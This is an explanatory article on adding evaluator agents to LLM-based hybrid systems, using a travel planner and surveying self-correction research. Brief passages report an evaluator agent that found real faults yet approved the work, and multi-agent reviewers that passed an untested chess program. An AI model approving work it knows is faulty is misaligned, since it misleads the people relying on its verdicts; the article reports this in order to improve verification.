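# Adding an evaluator agent to a hybrid system built on a language model

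## What a hybrid system is and what an evaluator agent does

A hybrid system combines a language model with other parts, such as databases, solvers, rules or other models. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes a reply to the text it receives. It can draft an itinerary or answer a customer, but it has no live record of seats and prices, and its arithmetic can be wrong. Engineers therefore connect it to parts that hold the records and do the arithmetic.

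*LLM-Symbolic Systems* (Winikoff, 2026) describes three ways to arrange the parts of a hybrid system. The language model can be at the top and call the other parts as tools. A rule-based program can be at the top and call the model when it needs language. Or the model and the program can be peers, each able to call the other. For an airline's customer service, Winikoff favours putting the model at the top, since the customer is talking to the model.

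The generator, usually a language model, produces the output. An evaluator agent examines that output, gives a verdict and returns feedback. "Agent" here means a program that can take steps of its own, such as querying a database or opening a web page, before it reaches the verdict. Many hybrid systems have a generator but no evaluator.

### A travel planner without an evaluator

A hypothetical travel planner has three parts: a language model, a database of flights and hotels, and a budget calculator. The language model turns a traveller's request into database queries, picks flights and a hotel from the results, sends the prices to the calculator, and writes a day-by-day plan around the total. The planner then sends the plan to the traveller without checking it.

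Suppose two people want to fly from Dublin to Lisbon on a Thursday and return on the Sunday. Flights and hotel together may cost at most €1,200, the hotel must have a lift, and one of the travellers cannot manage steep climbs. The database returns flights at €270 per person for the round trip and a hotel with a lift at €240 a night. The language model then mistakenly sends the calculator two nights instead of three.

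| Item | In the plan | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flights, two people | €540 | €540 |
| Hotel at €240 a night | 2 nights, €480 | 3 nights, €720 |
| Total | €1,020 | €1,260 |

The calculator adds its inputs correctly and returns €1,020. The plan therefore shows €180 of the budget left, but the trip actually costs €60 more than the limit. The plan also schedules a steep walk up through the Alfama district to the castle on Friday afternoon, a fault that checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal. The plan still reads well, and the travellers discover the faults when they reach the payment page and later when they climb the hill.

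Errors like the miscounted nights also occur in real tests. Winikoff examined the failures of two 2025 models on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model serves airline customers using a database and a written policy. One ground for cancelling under the policy is having booked within the last 24 hours. In one test case the customer had booked between 24 and 48 hours earlier, but both models, Qwen3-Max and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, treated the booking as recent enough because they looked at the date and ignored the time. A few lines of code comparing two timestamps would have caught this error. Of the 50 Qwen3-Max conversations Winikoff examined, seven failed, three of them because the model misapplied the policy.

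### The same plan with an evaluator

An evaluator agent now sits between the language model and the traveller. It starts with rule checks, which are tests that ordinary code or a solver runs and that give the same answer every time. One counts the nights between arrival and departure, multiplies them by the room rate in the database, adds the fares and compares the total with €1,200, and the plan fails this check. Another looks up the hotel's record and confirms that the hotel has a lift.

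It is much harder to write code that decides whether an afternoon suits someone who cannot manage steep climbs, so the evaluator uses a judge, a language model that assesses an output. The judge receives the plan and the traveller's own words, and flags Friday's walk. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that operate a phone, divides its scoring the same way. Code checks whether a message went to the right recipient or an alarm has the right settings, while a judge scores matters such as communication style against written criteria.

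Rule checks and judges both compare the plan with something outside it, the grounding material. This is everything the output had to be consistent with: the request, the instructions, the retrieved documents, the tool results and the state of the world. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) calls it "the world". For the travel planner, it includes the traveller's message, the flight and hotel records, and the calculator's inputs as well as its answer. The calculator's sum is correct, so an evaluator that received only the answer, €1,020, would have no basis for flagging an error.

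The evaluator then sends the language model a feedback report, which may contain a score, a list of defects, evidence or a proposed repair. Here the evaluator might report that the hotel line covers only two of the three nights, that the true total is €1,260, that a room at €220 a night or less would fit the budget, and that Friday's walk should be replaced with a flat one, such as the riverside at Belém. The language model queries the database again, finds a hotel with a lift at €205 a night, and writes a new plan that costs €1,155. The evaluator repeats every check, since the new hotel could introduce a new fault, and this time releases the plan.

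This cycle of producing, judging and revising is the revision loop. AWS's *Evaluator reflect-refine loop patterns*, a design guide from Amazon's cloud business, describes the same steps for an agent that drafts a policy summary. The loop ends when the output meets the criteria or is approved, or when the loop reaches a retry limit. The limit matters because some requests have no acceptable answer. If every hotel with a lift costs more than €220 a night, a planner without a limit could keep revising for ever.

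### The four jobs

The evaluator did four things with the Lisbon plan. It detected that the plan was faulty, located the fault in the hotel line, proposed a repair, and decided whether to release the plan. An evaluator may do one of these well and another badly, so a designer has to provide for each.

Graph colouring, a standard puzzle in computer science, shows how they differ. The task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. SOFAI-LM, a system that Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, built largely at IBM, scores a language model's colouring $y$ as follows:

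$$C(y)=\frac{\text{links whose two ends have different colours}}{\text{all links}}$$

Suppose five points have the links A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D and D–E, and three colours are allowed. If the language model paints A, B and D red and C and E blue, the link A–B fails and the other four hold, so $C(y)=4/5=0.8$. This score is enough to detect a fault, because a valid colouring scores 1, but a generator that received only "0.8" would have to search for the failed link. Naming A–B locates the fault, and "paint B green" is a repair. The release decision in SOFAI-LM has three possible outcomes. The system accepts a colouring that reaches the required score. Otherwise it sends feedback and calls the language model again, up to a fixed number of attempts, and if that fails or progress stalls, it passes the problem to a slower reasoning model.

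An evaluator can detect faults and still make the wrong decision about whether to release the work. In March 2026 Anthropic described a system in which one Claude agent builds a web application and another tests it by clicking through the running program as a user would. In early runs the evaluator found genuine faults, reasoned that they were minor, and approved the work. Its grading became reasonable only after several rounds of reading the logs and rewriting its instructions. A developer who saw only the approvals might have concluded that the evaluator could not find faults, and tried to improve its fault detection instead of its release decisions.

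The rule that turns findings into a decision also needs thought. In Anthropic's system each criterion had a hard threshold, and a stage of work failed if any one criterion fell short. For some tasks *KnowU-Bench* instead blends the result of its rule checks with the judge's score:

$$S=\lambda S_{\text{rule}}+(1-\lambda)S_{\text{llm}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. A blend suits a benchmark that compares systems, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whether the travel planner should release a plan. With $\lambda=0.5$, a plan that exceeds the budget (0) but gets the judge's top score (1) would score 0.5, even though the travellers cannot pay for it.

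### Missed defects and false alarms

An evaluator can also fail, either by passing a faulty output (a missed defect) or by flagging a sound one (a false alarm).

Kumar and colleagues give an example of a missed defect from RAGTruth, a collection of machine-written answers in which human annotators marked the errors. A user asked for the average cost of adding a second storey to a house. The system found three passages and replied that they did not settle the cost, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The answer looked properly cautious, and the error could be found only by comparing it with the passages. A judge that received only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, but the same judge flagged it once it also received the passages.

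A false alarm in the travel planner might be a report that the hotel has no lift, when the database lists one. The generator responds by dropping a suitable hotel and may replace it with a more expensive or worse one, so the evaluator has introduced a fault into the plan.

An evaluator's detection rate is the share of faulty outputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs it flags. Either rate is misleading without the other, because an evaluator that flags everything detects every faulty output. Kumar and colleagues tested a checker built on a small model that judges whether a statement follows from a text. On 200 pairs of summaries, each with one sound summary and one containing invented material, it flagged 96% of the faulty summaries and 92% of the sound ones. The high false-alarm rate made it useless for the task. The same checker did well on answers that stay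 closer to the wording of their sources.

### Judging at run time and testing before release

People use the word "evaluation" for two activities. An evaluator agent judges outputs while the system runs, and its verdict determines what happens to each one. Developers also test a system before they release it and use the results to decide what to change. *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls the first online evaluation and the second offline evaluation.

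Developers of the travel planner might test it by collecting 300 old requests, working out in advance what a correct plan for each must contain, and counting how many plans pass. τ²-bench is a test of this sort, and Qwen3-Max scored 71% on its airline tasks. That score can help someone choose a model, but it can't prevent an error in a particular customer's booking. At run time, the evaluator must judge a single plan without an answer key, perhaps in a few seconds.

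Offline tests miss a lot if they cover only the language model. Xia and colleagues point out that an agent also contains components outside the model, and that flawed reasoning or incorrect use of a tool may stay hidden unless someone tests the whole agent. In the case of the €1,020 total, the calculator would pass any test of its arithmetic, but the fault arose in what the language model sent to it. When the evaluator catches a fault at run time, the request that exposed it is also worth adding to the stored requests for offline tests.

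### Where the idea comes from

The idea of steering by error is older than language models. In 1943 Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined negative feedback as controlling an object's behaviour by the "margin of error" between the object and its goal. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces their essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but the essay became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves.

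The English psychiatrist Ashby described a limit on this kind of control in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A regulator that senses only the error, after it has appeared, can succeed only in part. Kumar and colleagues classify a judge that receives only the output as this kind of regulator, and argue that the grounding material gives it the information it lacks. Most of the numerical predictions they derived from the theory failed, so the comparison is more useful as a source of design questions than as a law about evaluators.

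*Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) proposes SOFAI, short for Slow and Fast AI, in which a "metacognitive" agent monitors two solvers and chooses between them. The fast solver answers from past experience, while the slow solver reasons and uses more resources. The agent accepts the fast answer if time or memory is short, or if the fast solver's confidence is high enough relative to the expected reward. Otherwise, it estimates whether the slow solver's extra reward would outweigh the extra resources it uses.

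This was mostly a decision about whether to release an answer, and it relied on the confidence that the fast solver reported. *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (2024) explains that the first SOFAI gave its solvers no feedback when they failed, and that the second version added it. SOFAI-LM later built the feedback loop around a language model. In *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, an IBM article on the project, Brodsky writes that the separate layer lets an organisation update the evaluators when its guidelines change, without changing the solvers.

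Two early systems, both from March 2023, added critique and revision to language models. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Its prompts asked for feedback that was "specific", locating a fault by naming the phrase to change, and "actionable", proposing a repair by naming a change to make. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divided the work among an Actor, an Evaluator that scored each attempt, and a Self-Reflection model that turned the score into written advice for the next attempt. The Evaluator could be a simple rule instead of a language model. In a text game about household tasks, the rule signalled trouble when the agent took more than 30 actions, or kept repeating an action and getting the same response. With that rule the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks.

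*A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) classes both systems as internal feedback, which comes from the agent itself, and puts feedback from outside models and tools in a separate class. The travel planner's budget check belongs in the outside class because it draws on the database. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a short guide to pairing a generator with an evaluator, gives two signs that the arrangement suits a task: feedback demonstrably improves the output, and the language model can supply useful feedback. Self-Refine met both on most of its seven tasks, with an average gain of about 20 percentage points. It failed the second on mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the solutions was that "everything looks good", and the scores barely changed.

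## Why a system without an evaluator leaves its errors in place

An error can stay in a hybrid system's output for two reasons. The system may never go back to check the output. Or it may ask the same language model to review the output without giving it a database record, a test result or anything else it lacked the first time. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. It is tempting because it needs only one more prompt. It repairs some errors but also introduces errors into some correct outputs.

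### Systems that never look back

The Lisbon plan remained one hotel night short because the travel planner never went back to check it. The request included the travel dates, but no step compared them with the hotel line.

Conclusions that an agent reaches partway through a task can persist in the same way. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, studied agents that diagnose faults in computer services. The agents followed ReAct, a common pattern in which a language model alternates between reasoning and calling tools, with no step for revising earlier conclusions. In one example, a flash sale sends a surge of requests through a chain of services until the database at the end runs out of memory. The memory error looks like the cause, so an agent that cannot revise its findings stops there. The operators restart the database, but the requests that overloaded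 it keep coming.

When the researchers changed only the order in which agents examined the services, the agents' success in most of their repeated runs improved by 14% to 70%, depending on the model. The agents had kept early wrong beliefs despite later evidence against them. To fix this, IBM gave the bookkeeping to an ordinary program, which puts a service's neighbours back on the list for examination whenever the finding about that service changes. This system averaged seven times the ReAct agents' score on a measure of consistent accuracy, but it also controlled which evidence the language model received, so the gain can't be attributed to re-examination alone.

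### The arithmetic of a second look

Suppose a share $a$ of first outputs is sound. Revision spoils a share $b$ of them, the break rate, and leaves $a(1-b)$. The other $1-a$ are faulty, and revision repairs a share $f$ of those, the fix rate, which adds $(1-a)f$. Accuracy after one revision is therefore:

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)f$$

Take 1,000 travel plans, of which 800 are sound ($a=0.80$), and a fix rate of 0.30. Revision repairs 60 of the 200 faulty plans. With a break rate of 0.05 it spoils 40 sound ones, and accuracy rises to 0.82. With a break rate of 0.10 it spoils 80, and accuracy falls to 0.78. Revision breaks even when the repairs equal the losses, $(1-a)f = ab$, which gives

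$$b = \frac{(1-a)f}{a} = \frac{0.20 \times 0.30}{0.80} = 0.075$$

The break-even breakage rate $b$ falls as the generator gets more accurate. At the same fix rate, it is 0.30 for a generator that is right half the time and about 0.016 for one that is right 95% of the time.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses the same equation, with the names "recovery rate" and "harm rate", to analyse 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered a question and then revised its answer with no new evidence. Two of the results happen to have the same fix rate:

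| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Fix rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Break rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Accuracy after revision | 43.0% | 88.2% |

The smaller model changed correct answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger model's rate, but it still gained 25.5 points because it had so few correct answers to begin with. The larger model changed 5.4% of its correct answers to wrong ones, which was above its break-even rate of about 4.2%, so its score fell.

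Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of Zhang's 28 model settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. In an experiment with 11 models on BoolQ, a more forceful instruction to switch answers increased harmful changes more than helpful ones, and accuracy fell on average even with the neutral wording.

A system can also revise only some of its answers. Zhang trained small predictors to choose which answers to revise, using signals such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. On the causal test, however, selective revision left Qwen3-Coder-30B at 56.1%, while revising everything would have raised it to 83.7%. These results are exploratory, but they show that a poor choice of which answers to revise can hurt accuracy as much as a poor revision.

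### The 2023 experiments

The best-known evidence against unaided revision is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023). They had a model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again given that review, for up to two rounds. They used GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. In a separate condition, they checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the loop as soon as an answer was right.

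| Model and test | First answer | After two unaided rounds | Guided by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

With the answer key, the loop leaves correct answers alone, so it never breaks one. The key also reveals which answers are wrong, which eliminates one option on a multiple-choice question. With that help, GPT-3.5 corrected about a third of its GSM8K errors, so it could often produce the right solution. Without the key, it was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They also attribute the sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA to wrong options that often look relevant,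 because a prompt to reconsider pushes the model towards one of them.

Deployed systems have no answer key, and a system that had one wouldn't need the language model. The comparison still matters for the travel planner because a budget check provides some of the information an answer key would. It can show that a plan is over the limit even when the best plan is unknown.

Some earlier successes had depended on answer keys. According to Huang and colleagues, Reflexion's gains in question answering came from a loop that used the key to check whether an answer was right. They also traced one of Self-Refine's gains to a weak first prompt. When they reran the original prompts on a constrained writing task, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

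Adding more copies of the same model did not solve the problem either. When three instances of GPT-3.5 debated each GSM8K question over two rounds, producing nine responses, they reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote over nine separate answers.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed this research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and concluded that feedback was the bottleneck, because models could often use good criticism but could not reliably produce it. They found no convincing success on general tasks from prompting alone. Correction did work when reliable feedback came from outside the model, such as from a program that runs the code the model wrote, or when the model had been trained for correction on a large amount of data. It also worked on tasks unusually well suited to self-checking, such as those whose answers split into parts that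 the model can check one at a time. The survey also says that a fair test should start from the best first answer the system can produce, because otherwise revision is credited with improvements that come from instructions that belonged in the original prompt.

### Why models miss their own errors

A model may leave an error in place because it lacks the information needed to correct it, or because it has the information but fails to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these cases by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The errors ranged from simple false statements, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions.

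Tsui measured the difference as a "blind spot":

$$\text{blind spot} = 1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error is its own instead of the user's. A model that recovers in 80% of cases when the error is the user's, and in 20% when it is its own, has a blind spot of 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-source models without reasoning training, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models already had much of the missing ability but did not use it.

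Training data is a likely explanation. Words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however", are almost absent from the example conversations that developers use to train ordinary chat models. The typical example contains none, compared with 30 and 170 in two collections of text written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction cut the blind spot by 76.0%.

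Pasting the generator's output into a fresh conversation with the same model, so that the errors appear to be someone else's, would not make a reliable evaluator. Results with planted errors may not carry over, because the model may have had no tendency to make those errors itself. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. For the travel planner, a fresh conversation might reveal an occasional miscounted night, but the model would miss most of the errors it had missed before.

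A stronger model makes fewer errors, but those that remain may be harder to find. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-Chat, which solved 94% of them, repaired 16.7% of its wrong answers without help. GPT-3.5 repaired 26.8% and Claude 3 Haiku 29.1%, though both had solved far fewer problems. Li proposes that the errors strong models still make are "deeper", such as misreading the problem, while weaker models make many arithmetic slips that a second pass can catch.

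The evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and repaired five, so the uncertainty range for its fix rate (6% to 35%) includes the rates of the other two models. The models also classified their own errors. Results for newer models are mixed. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) counted how answers changed on BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning questions. Their counts imply that Gemini 3 Pro repaired 9% of its errors on the open-ended questions, the lowest rate of five models, but 25% on the multiple-choice ones, the second highest. It is safer to conclude that a strong model has few errors to fix and many correct answers that revision could spoil.

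Li also found that a model can correct a wrong answer by solving the problem again, without first recognising the mistake. Claude 3 Haiku judged only 10% of its wrong solutions to be wrong, yet corrected 29% of them when told to check its work and correct any errors. Li and Tsui tested revision only on wrong answers, so their figures are fix rates, and it is unknown how many correct answers the same prompts would make wrong.

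### Where unaided revision does help

Other experiments found gains. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares correction methods on mathematics, everyday knowledge and code, with about 100 questions per test. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine, a cycle of criticism and rewriting, raised accuracy from 86.5% to 91.7% on GSM8K, from 75.1% to 81.8% on a harder mathematics test, and from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

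These gains count against any claim that self-correction never works, but some of them are weak evidence that the model can find its errors. On GSM8K, the model scored 92.0% when told to reason step by step before its first answer, slightly more than with Self-Refine. On GPQA, the starting score is suspiciously low, since guessing would score 25% in the usual four-option format. Some of that gain may have come from the second answer being in a format the scoring program could read. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) documents this effect in small and medium-sized models, and separates the share of an apparent gain due to better content from the share due to repaired formatting.

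CorrectBench compares Reflexion with and without external tools. Reflexion lowered accuracy on five of six tests when it had no tools, including by 18.8 points on GSM8K, but raised accuracy on all six when it had them.

Unaided revision works best where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Stav and colleagues tested this with SAT problems, which require assigning true or false to each variable so that a logical formula holds. Finding the values can be very hard, but checking them only takes substitution. A second pass raised accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. No model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong. On subtasks such as recommending a film, where the question gives little to check against, the models gained almost no accuracy or lost some.

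Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* that, in theory, a model should not benefit from rereading its first answer. They reason that the answer came from the question and the model itself, so it adds no information about the truth, and unaided revision amounts to answering again. In their mathematics tests, four of five models did no better by revising an answer than by answering again, and the fifth did slightly worse. When the models estimated the rating that went with a film review, revision made all five less accurate. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 followed the same general pattern.

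The argument is right that a second pass adds no new information, but it leaves out computation. In the SAT problems, the formula already determines whether an answer is correct, and a second pass gives the model a chance to do the checking it skipped. The study's human participants received no new information either, yet their average accuracy on the mathematics questions rose from 83% to 88% as they noticed mistakes they could already have caught.

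Developers can train models to do this checking themselves. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model when, for example, its final answer passes an automatic check. They often reach an answer and re-examine it before replying. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this process in eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. More than 90% of the re-examinations left the answer unchanged, and for most models under 2% corrected a wrong answer. A good checker should confirm right answers, so the 90% is not a fault in itself. But the text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of what the models generated, and it raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

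The training seems to help mainly by improving the first attempt. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on worked solutions that contained either one candidate answer or six. Training on six raised first-answer accuracy by an average of 3.75 points, while the contribution of later re-examination grew by only 0.3.

Results on newer reasoning models vary by task. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of classifying astronomical observations, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% on its second pass and did not change any correct answers to wrong ones. The significance levels imply that it corrected only about ten answers in one mode and fifteen in another, which is a small sample. GPT-5.4 made no significant gain on the same test and changed some correct answers to wrong ones. *AhaPro* (2026) tracked how models changed their answers while solving Chinese picture puzzles. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected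 three of 99 wrong first answers, not counting one change between two closely related phrases, and changed three correct answers to wrong ones.

The 2023 finding that accuracy fell for every model on every test is therefore out of date. Some current models change very few correct answers to wrong ones, and they can correct errors that they can detect from the question. In the travel planner, a reasoning model might well recount the nights and find the missing one. But it can't work out that the hotel has closed its lift or that the fare has gone up, because those facts aren't in the conversation.

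*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) starts from the premise that a model cannot reliably criticise an attempted solution on its own, but can locate the gaps when given the evidence it lacked, a correct solution for comparison. The method trains the model to give the same criticism without the correct solution as it gives with it. One form of this training improved the revision loop, but ordinary fine-tuning on the criticisms made with the correct solution failed.

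### Revision with and without a user's comment

If missing information is the obstacle, even a short comment from someone who has it should help. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared how a model tried to improve faulty answers alone and with a simulated user's comment. They made the faulty answers by planting four kinds of error in each of the answers to 500 difficult requests. One kind was a missing essential detail, such as a database command that deletes all users instead of only inactive ones. They repeated the comparison on 1,000 real conversations in which users had complained about an answer.

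| Share of problems solved | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

Gemini 3 Flash repaired most planted errors unaided, which again shows how much current models have improved on those of 2023. It did worse on the problems that real users had raised, and the comments helped it more there. The figures for real conversations are less reliable, because the judge that decided whether each revision had solved the problem agreed poorly with human annotators on them (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It agreed well with them on the planted errors (0.81). Some simulated comments also explained how to fix the error, so part of the gain came from being told the answer.

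The study also tested whether a model can recognise a correction it could not make itself. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of revisions in which only one had removed the planted error. It chose the corrected revision in 87.7% of cases when it could repair the error unaided, but in 72.2% when it had needed the user's comment to do so. A generator and a judge built on the same model will therefore tend to miss the same errors, and a judge without the user's information may favour the uncorrected answer.

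### Missing and faulty verification in larger systems

Most of these experiments involve one model and one question. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied systems in which several language-model agents divide up a task, such as writing a program. They collected 1,642 traces (full records of runs) from seven open-source systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. Human experts developed the types from 150 traces, and an automatic annotator applied them to the rest.

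Cemri and colleagues attributed 8.2% of the failures they recorded to missing or incomplete verification, and 9.1% to incorrect verification. In one case ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, wrote an unusable chess program that passed its review. The reviewers had checked things like whether the code compiled, but had not tested the program against the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues found such superficial checks in many systems, even where the instructions asked for thorough ones.

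A run with weak verification can still succeed, since an unchecked output may happen to be right. The annotator found missing or incomplete verification in 10% of successful ChatDev runs and 10% of failed ones. Incorrect verification was somewhat more common in failed runs (25%) than in successful ones (20%). Systems with explicit verifiers generally had fewer total failures, although they also differed in other ways.

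Experiments that change one system and keep its language model are better evidence. ChatDev originally passed work through a fixed sequence of stages. Cemri and colleagues turned the sequence into a loop that ended only when the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or after a maximum number of rounds. On a set of 32 small programming tasks, the loop raised success from eight programs (25.0%) to thirteen (40.6%). Without the loop, clearer instructions about roles and about what reviewers should test raised success to 34.4%. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems on which ChatDev already scored 89.6%, the loop raised the score only to 91.5%.

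The researchers also changed a mathematics system built with AG2, a toolkit for connecting agents, and ran each version six times on 200 problems. One version kept the original two agents and added instructions to their prompt to verify the solution step by step. Another had three agents: a solver, a coder and a verifier that reviewed their discussion and decided when to stop.

| Version | With GPT-4 | With GPT-4o |
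|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Prompt with verification steps | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Separate verifier agent | 85.50% | 88.83% |

With GPT-4o, the separate verifier and the longer prompt each brought a significant gain. With GPT-4, the verifier's gain was small enough to be due to chance, and the longer prompt, which added no agent, did better than the verifier.

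## Dividing the checks among rules, models and people

ChatDev's reviewers approved a chess program they had never tested against the rules of chess. A reviewer that must decide whether work is "good" must also decide what "good" means, and may check only what is easy to check. The designer of an evaluator agent can decide this in advance by listing the requirements separately and choosing a suitable checker for each.

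### Turning one question into several

A requirement is useful if a plan clearly meets it or fails it, and if a failure tells the generator what to change. "The hotel is suitable" is too broad. The designer can split it into narrower requirements: the hotel exists, it has a room free on every night of the trip, it has a lift, and its price leaves enough money for the flights. For the whole travel plan, the list might look like this:

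| Requirement | Checker | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| The dates exist and match the request | Rule check | A calendar settles it |
| Every flight and hotel is in the database | Rule check | Code can look up each name, and language models sometimes invent plausible ones |
| The total is within €1,200 | Rule check | It takes only arithmetic on recorded prices |
| The flights connect | Rule check | Code can compare arrival, departure and minimum transfer times |
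| At least one plan can satisfy the request | Solver | The answer requires a search through combinations of flights and hotels |
| The plan respects the traveller's wishes, such as no steep climbs | Judge | Travellers phrase their wishes in any way they like, and the database has no field for most of them |
| The tone suits the traveller | Judge | It depends on reading the text, and no record holds the answer |
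| A choice that the request leaves open, such as paying €60 more for a later flight | The traveller | Nobody else knows the preference |

A rule should check the budget because a language model can misstate its own totals. *TravelEval* (2026), a benchmark for travel-planning agents, includes a plan with a limit of 3,000 RMB. The model reported a total of 2,930 RMB, but the items it listed added up to 5,420 RMB. A few lines of code would catch this error, which a judge might miss by accepting the stated total.

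The check must also use the right evidence. *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan tasks on a phone, gives every task one of three checkers. One examines the tool calls, for tasks where particular operations must happen in a particular order. Another examines the final state of the database, for tasks with several valid routes to the same result. The third applies written criteria to behaviour such as asking the user to clarify a request. Many pairs of flights and hotels would satisfy the Lisbon request, so the checks should test whether a plan meets the requirements. Comparing it with one stored "correct" itinerary would reject sound plans.

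Designers can move some requirements from a judge to a rule. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TREK*, did this for every requirement in their travel benchmark, which has 800 tasks and an invented but consistent database of 212,530 records. They defined 13 kinds of traveller, such as elderly people or families with children, and listed the facilities that each kind needs. Code then checks whether the agent's bookings have a facility on the list. This takes little compute, but a plan can pass without meeting the traveller's needs. For example, a hotel with a lift could satisfy the check while the plan still included a steep climb to a castle. With map data, the designer could add a rule that limits the gradient of every walk, and keep the judge for wishes that no data describes.

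A third of the tasks in TREK are impossible because the request names a hotel that does not exist, needs a flight that nobody operates, or sets too low a budget. A lookup is enough to detect the first two faults. Proving that a budget is too low requires finding the cheapest possible trip, so the table assigns that check to a solver.

People are the most expensive checkers. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue for using them at only two points. Experts help to write and approve the checks once per field, and users complete an unclear request once per problem. The researchers keep people out of the revision cycle, partly because it would take too much of people's time. A person who keeps prompting the model can also unknowingly steer it to the right answer and then credit the model with finding it.

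Asking the user early can prevent many failures. *KnowU-Bench* includes vague requests, such as ordering lunch for someone whose tastes the agent must work out. The researchers sorted Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on these tasks by hand and attributed two thirds to insufficient clarification. An evaluator should therefore be able to return a question for the traveller as well as a list of defects.

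### How LLM-Modulo works

Kambhampati and colleagues called their design LLM-Modulo. They argued that language models cannot reliably plan or check plans, but are good at suggesting candidates for other programs to test. Those programs are the "critics". The version for travel planning works as follows:

1. A program combines the request with data on flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, and adds an example of the required format.
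2. The language model proposes a complete itinerary.
3. A format critic tests whether code can read the itinerary and whether any field is missing.
4. A bank of critics tests the itinerary against the requirements, such as the budget, the type of room and the minimum stay at each hotel.
5. A program called the metacontroller collects the objections and sends them back to the language model in a new prompt, with the original request and the failed itinerary.
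6. The language model proposes another itinerary. The cycle ends when every critic approves, or after ten rounds.

In one example, a traveller wanted three days in Myrtle Beach for at most $1,400. The critics flagged that the chosen room required a longer stay and that the third day's breakfast was not in the data.

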